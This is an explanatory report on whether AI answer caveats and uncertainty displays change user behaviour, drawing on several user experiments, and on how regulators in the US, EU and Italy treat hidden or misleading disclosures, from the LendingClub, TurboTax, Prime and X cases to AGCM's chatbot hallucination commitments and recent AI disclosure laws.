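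A product can also show doubt through graphics, without changing the model's text. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* on 192 people with university degrees, using the same kind of medical questions. Every group read the same answers from a small OpenAI model, half of which were again wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as a single bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a number for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

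None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% with the bar to 65.7% with no display, but they did change people's behavior. Red shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. With the diagram, people ran fewer web searches and opened the links in the answer 31.8% of the time, compared with 55.7% with no display.

The diagram was meant to make people careful, but it led them to check less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that it was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. That would be fine if its figures were reliable, but models often express high confidence in wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately did not limit the study to answers with good uncertainty figures.

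Checking doesn't guarantee a right answer either. One participant described verifying everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right. Blanchard and colleagues recommend that researchers measure separately whether people doubt an answer, try to check it, succeed in checking it and change their decision. A warning can lead people to doubt an answer and try to check it, yet still fail to protect them. In the chain from a written warning to one that works, all four steps are part of the last probability, that the user acts on the warning.

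The study is strong evidence that how an answer is displayed can change people's behavior even when the answer stays the same. But it doesn't isolate the effect of layout, because the three displays used different methods of estimating uncertainty and so differed in information as well as appearance.

### Hedges on the answers that are wrong

How much a hedge helps also depends on whether it appears on the right answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with a puzzle. A person who could see the finished pattern told an AI which piece to place, but couldn't see which piece the AI picked up. The AI often chose the wrong piece and then reported success in vague terms.

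The researchers showed 210 people recordings of such games and asked, after a move, whether they would accept it or step in. The moves were the same for everyone, but the information about them differed:

| What people saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| Plus an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Plus the description, and a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
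| Plus the description, and a hedge whenever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the AI's board | 30% | 65% |

With the original message, people accepted wrong moves as often as right ones. The exact description helped them catch errors without accepting fewer right moves, because they could compare it with what they had asked for. Well-placed hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 percentage points. Only about half of the wrong moves had a hedge, so the effect on those that did may have been larger.

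The researchers used the correct answers to decide where to place the hedges, which no product could do. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, most of the benefit disappeared. That uncertainty was no better than chance at distinguishing right moves from wrong ones in this study. For every 100 moves, about 64 of which were wrong, these hedges led people to question roughly 4 more wrong moves and 7 more right ones than the description alone did. The balance would be worse for an AI that makes fewer mistakes.

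Kim and colleagues' hedges were also unrelated to whether the answer was right, yet they improved accuracy. The difference is probably that their participants could look things up. A badly aimed hedge that leads someone to run a search costs them a minute. In the puzzle study, people had nothing to consult beyond the message, so they could only become more or less suspicious. (Poelitz and colleagues write that hedging in the earlier experiment did not improve accuracy, but this is a mistake, since accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%.)

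When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the games with three OpenAI models, the models seldom expressed doubt without help. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. The models' own uncertainty rose when instructions became vaguer, but it hardly rose when the researchers added similar-looking pieces, even though the models then made many more errors. A model that has no internal sign of doubt when it is wrong can't write a useful hedge, however the interface presents it.

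### If visible warnings are weak, does hiding them matter?

A company that hides its disclaimer in a collapsed section could argue that this does little harm if people ignore a fixed disclaimer even when they can see it.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Folding removes a share of whatever effect a warning has. Suppose a visible disclaimer leads 2% of readers to check an answer they would otherwise have accepted. If 30% of readers expand the answer, as in the earlier illustration, the figure falls to 0.6%. None of these experiments was large enough to detect that loss of 1.4 percentage points, but it would mean 14,000 fewer people checking for every million who read the answer.

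For a line such as "AI can make mistakes", the objection is largely right. The evidence that such a line works when clearly visible is so weak that better placement would probably help only a little. Google's health disclaimer is a less clear case because it also includes advice to consult a professional. The most similar intervention in these experiments, Yu and colleagues' panel, raised intentions slightly, but nobody knows whether it would have led anyone to see a doctor.

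The objection is much weaker for caveats specific to one answer, because they can help a reader tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and adds a caveat to 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. An answer with a caveat then has a 40% chance of being wrong (60 of 150), and one without has a chance of about 5% (40 of 850). If the interface hides every caveat, the reader can't tell which answers are riskier and faces a 10% chance of error with each one.

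Hiding such caveats could be worse than never writing them. A user who has learned elsewhere that the model adds caveats when it is unsure may take their apparent absence as reassurance, and so expect a 5% risk when the true risk is 10%. One of Kim and colleagues' participants reported that "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct" most of the time. But the group results show little of this effect. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with the unhedged answers slightly more often than the control group did, though they caught the wrong ones about as often.

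The experiments broadly support the distinction between general and specific messages. Hedges on particular answers changed what people decided, while most fixed disclaimers did not. An exact description of a puzzle piece helped people even though it expressed no doubt. Spearing and colleagues reduced the influence of a misleading article by correcting its claims, after a general warning about AI had failed. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera, Perer and Hong found that describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors on three kinds of task.

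Making a warning specific isn't enough to make it useful. Red shading on individual words was the most specific display that Villavicencio and colleagues tested, and it made people agree with the AI more. The puzzle hedges that followed the model's own uncertainty did more harm than good. The objection therefore still applies to badly aimed doubt, and hiding such doubt might leave users no worse off. Whether hiding a caveat harms users depends on how good the caveat was, so a company has to test the model as well as the interface to find out.

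None of these studies tested a caveat like the one in OpenAI's dizziness answer, either. That caveat doesn't suggest the answer is wrong, and most readers can safely ignore it. An average over all readers would hide its value, so an experiment would have to measure its effect on the readers it applies to.

The position of a hedge affects how easily an interface can hide it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the answer opened with the hedge, so a "Show more" button would have left it visible. The caveat in the dizziness answer comes near the end, where such a button could hide it. Developers could keep some caveats visible by training models to put them first, although a summary could still drop them.

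None of the experiments described here showed a caveat to one group and folded the same caveat away for another. Todkar came closest on typography, and Villavicencio and colleagues came closest on display in general. An experiment on folding would not need to be very large. Suppose a visible hedge raises people's accuracy when the AI is wrong from 43.6% to 52.0%, as first-person hedges did, and a folded hedge keeps 30% of that gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between visible and folded hedges, researchers would need about 1,130 responses to wrong answers in each group. If each person saw four wrong answers, each group would need about 280 people, or perhaps 400 because one person's responses tend to be similar. At the $5 that Kim and colleagues paid each participant, three groups of 400 would cost about $6,000.

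## Enforcement against buried or misleading disclosures

To bring a case, the FTC only has to establish that a screen was likely to mislead people, and it has done so over icons, buttons and small type. This takes less evidence than researchers need to find out whether a caveat still works when the interface collapses it, because they have to measure what readers do.

### Net impression, and clear and conspicuous

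Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To win a deception case, the agency must prove that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning important to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Some writers likewise define dark patterns by their effect rather than by the designer's intent.

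Courts and regulators judge the net impression a reasonable consumer takes from the whole presentation, not just the literal text. In a 2006 case, a company had mailed people checks for a few dollars that looked like payment of a small debt. According to fine print on the back, cashing the check would start a monthly internet service. The appeals court ruled against the company, writing that a mailing can mislead "even though the solicitation also contains truthful disclosures".

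When a claim would mislead people without some further fact, the company must disclose that fact clearly and conspicuously, so that it is hard to miss and easy to understand. *.com Disclosures* (2013), the FTC staff's guide to online advertising, explains that a disclosure is "measured by its performance", meaning how consumers actually perceive and understand it. A disclosure that nobody sees does not change the claim's net impression.

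This standard covers whether the interface shows the warning and whether people notice and understand it. It doesn't require anyone to act on the warning, so a borrower who reads about a fee and takes the loan anyway has been properly informed.

The FTC's staff allow a disclosure to limit a claim but not to contradict it, so a company that charges a fee can't advertise "no fees" and correct this in a footnote, however large the type. A screen can also break the law even if most people understand it, because the staff count misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" as a violation.

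### The FTC's advice on layout

The 2013 guide is unusually specific about screens:

| Design feature | Advice from FTC staff |
|---|---|
| Proximity | Put the disclosure as close as possible to the claim, and work it into the claim itself if it is short. |
| Size | Type at least as large as the claim is more likely to work. |
| Contrast | Use a color that stands out from the background. |
| Scrolling | Avoid it if possible. Otherwise tell people what they will find further down. "Details below" is too vague, and a scroll bar isn't enough of a hint. |
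| Hyperlinks | Don't use them for facts that are integral to the claim. Labels such as "more information" or "disclaimer" are probably inadequate. |
| Icons | A symbol alone is unlikely to work as the label of a link. |
| Terms of use | Don't put necessary disclosures there, even if users click "I agree". |

The FTC's guidance on how close a disclosure should be to the claim it qualifies became stricter over time. The first edition, from 2000, asked only for disclosures "near, and when possible, on the same screen", as the FTC noted when it published the new edition.

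The guide is stricter about health and safety disclosures. It includes a mock advertisement for a picnic cooler that may not keep food cold enough to stop bacteria growing when the temperature is above 80°F. The seller has put this warning behind a link labeled "Important Health Information", but the staff consider even that label insufficient and want the warning immediately next to the claim.

The staff also advise companies to check how many people click on a link to a disclosure, and to convey the information another way if few do. For short messages that others may repost, they suggest putting the disclosure at the beginning, where it is less likely to be cut off.

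None of this guidance is law, and following it doesn't protect a company from a lawsuit. In June 2022 the FTC asked the public how to revise the guide, complaining that some firms were citing it to justify burying disclosures behind hyperlinks. The comment period ended that August, but the FTC doesn't seem to have published a revised edition.

*Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a September 2022 report by FTC staff, groups dark patterns by their effect: creating false beliefs, hiding or delaying important information, leading to unauthorized charges, or undermining privacy choices. One of its examples of hidden information is a lender that put a fee behind a question mark icon. The FTC doesn't appear to have replaced the report.

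### LendingClub's fee behind a question mark

LendingClub runs a website where people apply for personal loans from a partner bank. From 2012 to mid-2018 it advertised these loans as having "no hidden fees". It also deducted an origination fee of 1% to 6% before paying out the money. Someone who borrowed $6,000 with a 5% fee received $5,700 but had to repay the full $6,000 plus interest.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. LendingClub Corporation* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California went through the application screen by screen. The offer page showed the loan amount in bold and the words "No hidden fees" under a masked smiley face. Applicants had to click or hover over a small green dot with a white question mark, next to the annual percentage rate, to learn about the fee on that page. Phone users had to tap the rate itself. In June 2017 the company added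 a fine-print footer that mentioned the fee.

Applicants then reached a page with the cost statement that federal lending law requires. On most screens they had to scroll down to see the line about the fee, and until January 2017 some phone users could finish the application without scrolling past it. On the final page, applicants read that the full amount they had requested was "on the way".

LendingClub had therefore disclosed the fee accurately in several places. The court wrote that a reasonable judge could find, based on the layout alone, that the fee was hidden. But it held that a reasonable judge could also find the opposite, partly because the cost statement complied with lending law. The company had also presented testimony that another regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reviewed the application page by page and did not object to how it disclosed the fee. Deciding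 between these views required weighing the evidence at a trial.

Some of that evidence came from an experiment very similar to the one missing from research on AI caveats. Yoram Wind, a marketing professor whom LendingClub hired as an expert, randomly assigned real applicants on the live website to see either the existing disclosures or a version of the offer page that stated the fee openly, as the FTC wanted. In a later survey of about 600 borrowers from each group, 94.1% of those who had seen the open version said they had received the amount they expected, compared with 88.9% of those who had seen the existing one.

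Wind called this a small difference. The share who didn't say yes was nearly twice as high in one group as in the other (11.1% versus 5.9%), and with groups of this size the difference is unlikely to be chance. LendingClub's website issued over 3 million loans between April 2013 and February 2019. If the 5.2-percentage-point gap applied to all of them, about 156,000 more borrowers would have been surprised or unsure.

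That figure is only a rough guide. About a fifth of borrowers answered the survey, and they knew it came from their lender. The FTC also objected that the question never mentioned the fee. Both groups later saw the federal cost statement, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a prominent notice rather than the effect of disclosing the fee. The old version also lacked the "no hidden fees" claim, which LendingClub had already removed. In a second experiment, Wind restored the claim for some applicants and concluded that it made people slightly more likely to understand the fee, a result that is hard to explain.

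In the second experiment, 18.8% of applicants who saw the open version went on to take a loan, compared with 18.9% to 19.7% for three versions of the old page. More people apparently understood the fee when it was in plain view, but few if any turned down the loan because of it. Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants were similarly insensitive to the price of a data protection plan. According to the FTC, LendingClub had rejected clearer disclosures because it believed they would drive applicants away, a belief this result does not support.

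LendingClub agreed to pay $18 million to settle the fee claim and other charges. The FTC also required it to disclose clearly and conspicuously the amount of any up-front fee and the total that borrowers would receive. The company had already put the FTC's preferred wording on its offer page in February 2019. According to the FTC, refunds totaled more than $17.6 million, which is less than 1% of the $2 billion or more that LendingClub collected in origination fees over those six years.

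### Intuit and the word "free"

Intuit sells TurboTax, a program for preparing tax returns. Its advertisements emphasized that TurboTax Free Edition cost nothing, and usually added that it was for "simple tax returns". Most American taxpayers don't have simple returns by Intuit's definition, which at various times has excluded people with unemployment income, education expenses or a mortgage deduction. Intuit let anyone start in the free edition on its website, then told people who entered disqualifying information to upgrade to a paid product before filing.

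Better typography would have solved only part of this problem. A person who had been out of work for a month could read "simple tax returns" in large type and still not know that their return didn't count as simple.

In 2022 the FTC asked a federal court to immediately block Intuit's TurboTax advertisements and lost. It then brought the case before its own administrative law judge, who found that the advertisements were likely to mislead a significant minority of consumers. The FTC's commissioners agreed in January 2024 and held that explanations on the TurboTax website didn't cure the deception. When Intuit pointed out that few customers had complained, the commissioners replied that people's willingness to complain about fraud varies widely and that the largest frauds have the lowest complaint rates.

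The FTC's order was to last 20 years. According to Signegy's *Fifth Circuit Voids FTC's TurboTax 'Free' Advertising Order* (2026), a blog post by a software vendor, it barred Intuit from calling a product free unless it was free for everyone or the company clearly disclosed what share of taxpayers qualified. A percentage would have been more useful than the word "simple", because readers would see at once that they may well have to pay.

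In March 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against Intuit for reasons unrelated to fine print. Jones (2026), in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, wrote for the court that claims of deceptive advertising resemble old common-law claims of fraud and deceit, so the Constitution requires a federal court to decide them, not an agency's own judge. She called the order "remarkably broad" but didn't decide whether the advertisements were deceptive. The case went back to the FTC, which may face a higher standard of proof and will have to explain why it still needs an order, since Intuit stopped running the advertisements years ago.

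The court also left open whether accurate text on a website can correct an advertisement. Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported the FTC, had argued that it can't, because showing people a web address doesn't show them what the website says. That seems right for television, but it is harder to apply to a search result or an app, where the fuller text may be one tap away.

### Epic Games and the purchase button

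In December 2022 Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million to settle FTC charges about the game's buttons. According to the FTC's complaint, the buttons were confusing and inconsistent, and a single press could buy an item. The complaint said some players were charged when they tried to wake the game from sleep mode, pressed a button while it was loading, or only wanted to preview an item.

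In this case, the layout let accidental actions count as consent rather than hiding a disclosure. This makes the case more relevant to an AI agent's approval requests than to a medical caveat.

The FTC cited more than a million complaints to Epic about unwanted charges, as well as warnings from Epic's employees. It also alleged that Epic used internal testing to make its cancellation and refund features harder to find.

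The order, which became final in March 2023, bars Epic from charging players without their affirmative consent and from locking the accounts of people who dispute a charge. It doesn't prescribe a particular button, but Epic announced that players now have to hold one down to confirm a purchase. The FTC issued this order through its own administrative process, as it did Intuit's, but Epic agreed to the order and so never asked a court to rule on that process.

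### Amazon Prime

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over the screens for joining and leaving Prime, its paid membership program. It alleged that Amazon made it hard to find the option to buy something without joining. One button for declining read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", a guilt-inducing refusal like those in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. Leaving Prime took at least six clicks over four pages, and Amazon's staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

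Much of the evidence came from Amazon's own files. Employees had described the subscription business as "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer", according to Mondaq's *FTC's Historic $2.5 Billion Settlement with Amazon over Deceptive Prime Subscription Practices*. Such remarks make it hard for a company to argue that its customers understood the screens, though they aren't necessary to prove deception because intent isn't part of the test.

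Days before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The law requires online sellers to disclose a subscription's terms first, so the violation was in the order of the screens, not their content. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that the judge also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague.

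Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, on the fourth day of the trial. According to the FTC, $1 billion was a penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon didn't admit wrongdoing (Consumers' Checkbook), and its spokesperson told Fortune that the company and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025).

The settlement requires Amazon to include a clear and conspicuous button for declining Prime, without the line about free shipping, and to present the terms before it collects billing information. Amazon must also let customers cancel through a simple process, using the same method they used to sign up.

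These terms bind only Amazon. The FTC tried to set similar requirements for all online subscriptions in 2024, but an appeals court struck down that rule in July 2025 because the agency had skipped required steps, according to Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026). The FTC started again in March 2026 with a notice in the Federal Register (2026), but for now it has to challenge bad subscription screens one company at a time. If the FTC adopts a new rule, it will replace the design terms in Amazon's settlement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

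### Refusal buttons and check marks in Europe

European regulators have more often compared how easy it is to choose each option on a screen. In January 2022 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook over their cookie banners. Visitors to google.fr, youtube.com and facebook.com could accept all cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them.

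The CNIL's main evidence was the screens, which its staff had inspected online after receiving complaints. French law requires free consent, and the CNIL reasoned that making refusal harder steers people toward accepting, so it didn't need to establish how many people would have refused. The cookie pop-up experiment by Nouwens and colleagues supports that reasoning. The companies had three months to make refusing as easy as accepting, after which they would owe €100,000 for each day of delay. Google introduced a "Reject all" button that spring.

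Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act is broader. It forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Like the FTC's deception test, it doesn't mention intent. But it covers only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and it excludes practices already covered by EU laws on unfair commercial practices and data protection. Those laws cover many dark patterns, so the article applies more narrowly than its wording suggests.

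The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, first applied Article 25 in a final decision in December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million. Part of the fine was for X's blue check mark. The mark had originally meant that the company had confirmed who was behind an account. X then began selling it to subscribers without meaningfully checking their identity, and the Commission found that this deceived users about which accounts were authentic. (The rest of the fine concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to its data.)

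X's help pages explained that the check mark came with a paid subscription, but someone who sees one beside a name has little reason to look up what it means. The Commission noted that platforms don't have to verify their users, but can't falsely claim to have done so. It gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the problem and let the company choose the new design.

The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, which would address dark patterns, addictive design and difficult cancellations across consumer services. It held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled a formal proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text before the act could become law.

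### True text and a misleading whole

A customer who looked hard enough could have found accurate information about LendingClub's fee, Prime's terms or X's check mark. The regulators still objected because they judged the screens by what people were likely to understand from ordinary use. So a company can't defend a misleading screen just by pointing to true text elsewhere in the product.

This principle is easiest to apply when the screen makes a claim that the hidden text would correct, such as "no hidden fees" or a mark that implies verification. Its requirements are less clear when the visible text is true but incomplete. For example, "This is usually orthostatic hypotension" is accurate about dizziness on standing up. A regulator would have to argue that, without the advice about when to see a doctor, it gives a reasonable reader the false impression that there is nothing to worry about.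 The FTC's rule covers omissions, so a regulator could make this argument, but none of these cases tested it.

The cases also provide less legal authority than the size of the payments suggests. LendingClub, Epic and Amazon all settled, and a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial even if it thinks it would win. Intuit was the only company here that contested a US order to the end, and that order no longer stands. Regulators also choose which companies to pursue, presumably favoring those with damaging internal emails and many complaints, so a design that no regulator has challenged isn't necessarily lawful.

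Nearly all of the cases concern money or personal data, where each click leaves a record and an agency can work out whom to repay. A missed medical caveat would leave no such record, and an agency would struggle to find the people affected. Even where records exist, the dollar totals are a poor measure of harm. Amazon's $2.5 billion includes a penalty, and the refunds are for an estimated number of people. LendingClub's refunds went to borrowers who had paid the fee, including some who might have taken the loan anyway.

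## What regulators require of warnings in AI products

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, also enforces consumer law. Between April and June 2025 it opened investigations into three chatbots: DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name; Le Chat, from the French company Mistral AI; and Nova AI, from the Turkish company Scaleup. AGCM suspected the companies of failing to tell users clearly enough that an AI can produce false information, which developers call "hallucination". The investigations concerned the small line of text under the input box, or the lack of one.

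### Choosing a free chatbot as a commercial decision

Italy's Consumer Code forbids companies from omitting information that people need for a commercial decision, or presenting it obscurely or too late. Such a decision is usually a purchase, but AGCM argued in its opening notice to DeepSeek that choosing one company's chatbot over a competitor's also counts. *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), from Italy's communications regulator AGCOM, quotes the notice at length. AGCM reasoned that without an adequate warning, people would choose DeepSeek in the mistaken belief that they could fully rely on its answers, and that the omission could also distort their later decisions about their health, money or legal problems.

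DeepSeek's chatbot was free. According to *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, in the Nova AI case AGCM cited several Italian court decisions holding that consumer law protects people even when they pay nothing.

DeepSeek's chat window displayed the notice "AI-generated, for reference only". AGCM considered this too generic and objected that it stayed in English even when the user wrote in Italian. DeepSeek's terms of use gave more specific warnings, saying that answers could contain errors and shouldn't be treated as professional advice. But to read them, users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page and click a link under "Legal & Safety", and the terms were also only in English. AGCM held that the terms couldn't make up for the weak notice. The FTC's staff similarly advise companies not to put necessary disclosures in terms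 of use.

Nova AI has no model of its own. Its paid version gives people access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through one app. AGCM noted that the original chatbots warn users about inaccuracies, but it found no such warning in Nova AI. A fixed disclaimer is part of the chatbot product, so another company's app can use the same model without displaying it.

According to AGCM's decision on the case (2026), Mistral argued in its defense that Le Chat's answers generally advise users, where necessary, to check the information or ask a professional. Mistral AI's *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, the document in which it offered changes, lists health, law and tax among the topics where this happens. Google made the same argument about AI Overviews, and neither company said how often its answers include such advice. Mistral also argued that everyone knows AI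 systems make mistakes, and that users had to accept its terms in a pop-up before their first chat.

AGCM never ruled on whether a caveat written by the model can replace a warning from the product, because the case ended in an agreement. The question matters for enforcement because an official can check a fixed banner with one screenshot but would need a large sample of answers to check Mistral's claim.

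### The new screens

All three companies offered changes, which AGCM made binding. The table compares these changes, with the Italian warnings in translation. The details for Nova AI come from PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

| | DeepSeek | Le Chat | Nova AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the input box or chat window | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." | Web: "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more." App: "Possible errors in the answers. Learn more." | A warning that answers may be inaccurate and need checking |
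| On the sign-up page | The same warning, before the "Register" button | A link to the terms of service | The same warning |
| Inside medical, legal and financial answers | "This answer is generated by AI. Check its accuracy." | None | None |
| What makes the warning appear in Italian | Writing in Italian | Setting the browser or app to Italian | Connecting from Italy (in the app) |

DeepSeek's warning inside sensitive answers replaced an earlier one. DeepSeek told AGCM that it already showed an English notice in such answers, which AGCM (2025) quotes as "This response is AI generated, for reference only". The new warning is clearer and in Italian, but it is still a fixed disclaimer. A question about a headache and one about a tax return get the same text, which doesn't suggest seeing a doctor or a lawyer. According to DeepSeek's *PS12942* (2025), the list of its commitments, the warning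 comes at the end of the answer, where people who stop reading early will miss it.

Le Chat's warning is weaker in the phone app than on the web. Mistral shortened it because the app has little room, and cut the words that tell people to check the answers.

The rule for choosing a warning's language also affects who can read it. An Italian whose browser is set to English will see Le Chat's warning in English. DeepSeek shows its warning in the language of the question. Mistral rejected that approach, partly because the interface would keep changing for people who write in several languages. DeepSeek chooses the language of its terms by the user's location, so someone who writes in Italian while on holiday in Paris should get an Italian warning but may get the terms in English.

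AGCM called the new banners effective because of their wording and language, their color, font and type size, and their links to the terms. In DeepSeek's case, it singled out the word "always" and the explicit mention of inaccuracies. Mistral promised larger type and more contrast but gave no type size or contrast ratio to check against.

AGCM cited no test of whether users notice the banners or check more answers because of them. Le Chat's web text is very close to ChatGPT's line about making mistakes and checking important information, and that line made no measurable difference in two experiments. However, AGCM's aim was narrower than preventing overreliance. It wanted people to be able to make an informed choice about whether, when and how to use the service, and a warning they notice once, at sign-up, may be enough to help them decide whether to use it.

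### Binding promises without a finding

AGCM closed all three cases without finding that anyone had broken the law (*The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*, 2026). It accepted commitments from DeepSeek on December 16, 2025, from Mistral on February 17, 2026, and from Nova AI on April 21, 2026, and imposed no fines. AGCM can fine a company €10,000 to €10 million for breaking its commitments, and can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days if it breaks them repeatedly.

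Because the companies settled, no court has ruled on whether choosing a free chatbot is a commercial decision. The commitments also don't bind other AI companies, as GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, notes about the DeepSeek case.

Mistral had already made all its changes except translating its website when AGCM accepted its offer. DeepSeek had 90 days to make its changes and report on them, and Nova AI had 60 days to make its changes and 90 to report. All these deadlines have passed, but AGCM doesn't seem to have published any of the reports. Outsiders could check most of the promised screens by opening the three products from an Italian connection.

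DeepSeek's other promise is harder to check. The company agreed to reduce false answers by filtering its training data, penalizing invented content during training and giving the model access to live search results. AGCM praised this as an experiment in self-correction. But PPC Land points out that DeepSeek only has to report that it took these steps, not show that its error rate fell. This is a pity, because fewer false answers would protect even the users who ignore the banner.

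AGCM opened another case in November 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust*. It is investigating Use AI, which sells access to GPT, Claude, Gemini and other models through one subscription. AGCM has doubts about the company's information on several subjects, including the risk of false output and how a trial turns into a monthly plan. The proceeding is due to finish within 270 days.

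### Which regulator is responsible

Italian law required AGCM to ask the communications regulator, AGCOM, for an opinion, because the companies had used the internet. AGCOM refused to give one in all three cases. It argued that chatbots such as DeepSeek work like search engines, since they gather information from the web and condense it into one answer. That would bring them under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces in Italy.

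AGCM replied that people also use chatbots to write poems and solve equations, and that DeepSeek searches the web only if the user turns that function on. AGCM staff typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek answered that it was well and asked how the user was. AGCM also argued that the Digital Services Act leaves consumer law in force, so its powers wouldn't depend on whether DeepSeek counted as a search engine.

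Only AGCM has decided the dispute in AGCM's favor, although PPC Land describes it as resolved that way. AGCOM reserved the right to act on its own and called for a new agreement on how the two authorities divide such cases.

The outcome could affect which designs a regulator can challenge. AGCOM cited the act's ban on deceiving or manipulating users, which could cover much more than a missing warning. But the ban applies to online platforms, which the act defines separately from search engines. So even if AGCOM establishes that DeepSeek is a search engine, it might be unable to use the ban.

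### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act would not have required DeepSeek or Nova AI to warn about false answers, BDK Advokati observes. Article 50, the act's main rule on what people must be told, has applied since August 2, 2026. It covers four kinds of disclosure:

- Companies must design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI.
- Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
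- Anyone who uses AI to publish a deepfake must disclose this. The same goes for AI-written text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.
- Organizations that use AI to recognize emotions, or to sort people by biometric data, must tell the people exposed to it.

People must receive this information in a "clear and distinguishable" way, no later than their first interaction or exposure. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (For smaller companies the lower figure is the limit.)

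The rule that people must be told they are talking to an AI has an exception for cases where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Someone who opens ChatGPT presumably knows what it is, so the rule may add little. It matters more for a telephone agent with a natural voice, or a customer service chat with a human name and photograph. A single notice at the start also meets the deadline for disclosure, but it would not help a person who begins to doubt, 400 messages later, whether they are talking to a machine.

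In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies until February 2027 to add the software-readable marks to output from generators already on the market, but left the date for telling people about chatbots unchanged. The Commission also set out to write guidelines on the article and a voluntary code of practice on labeling. The code's first draft, from December 2025, proposed a common icon built around the letters "AI". Letters should be easier to understand than the small symbol Apple put on its news summaries, though an icon shows only that AI was involved, not whether the content is true.

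### Companion chatbots and other US state laws

Several US states regulate companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can meet a person's social needs. New York's law took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 in January 2026. The table shows when these two laws and two others require a message.

| Law | Message | When it must appear |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, all users | The chatbot is artificial and not human | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled |
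| California SB 243, users known to be minors | The same, plus a reminder to take a break | At least every three hours of continuing conversation, by default |
| New York companion law, all users | The user is not communicating with a human | At the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that |
| Utah HB 452, mental health chatbots | The chatbot is an AI and not a human | Before first use, after seven days away, and whenever the user asks |
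| California AB 3030, AI-written clinical messages from health providers | AI generated the message, and how to reach a human | At the start of a letter or email, and throughout an online chat |

California's AB 3030 is the most specific of these about layout. It requires a disclaimer at the start of an email and on the screen throughout a chat. But the law covers only hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices, so it doesn't apply when someone asks a general chatbot about dizziness. It also exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

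The California and New York companion laws also require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. California lets people who have suffered an injury sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

A newer California law on companion chatbots available to children requires more than messages. It mandates default settings that only a parent can change, age checks, documented risk assessments, a published child safety policy, and limits on advertising and the use of data, according to *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie. The consent experiments suggest that parent-controlled defaults should have more effect than another line of text. But like Character.AI's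 limits on users under 18, they protect a teenager only if the age check works.

Another California law, AB 853, covers platforms' removal of labels from AI images and videos. Starting in January 2027, it is due to require large platforms to tell users when a file carries data about its origin, and to ban them from knowingly removing that data. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed it.

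Federal authorities have mostly gathered information. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and what they disclose to users and parents, but it did not require them to display any notice. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced the following month, would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of every conversation and every 30 minutes, six times as often as the state laws require.

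### What the rules leave out

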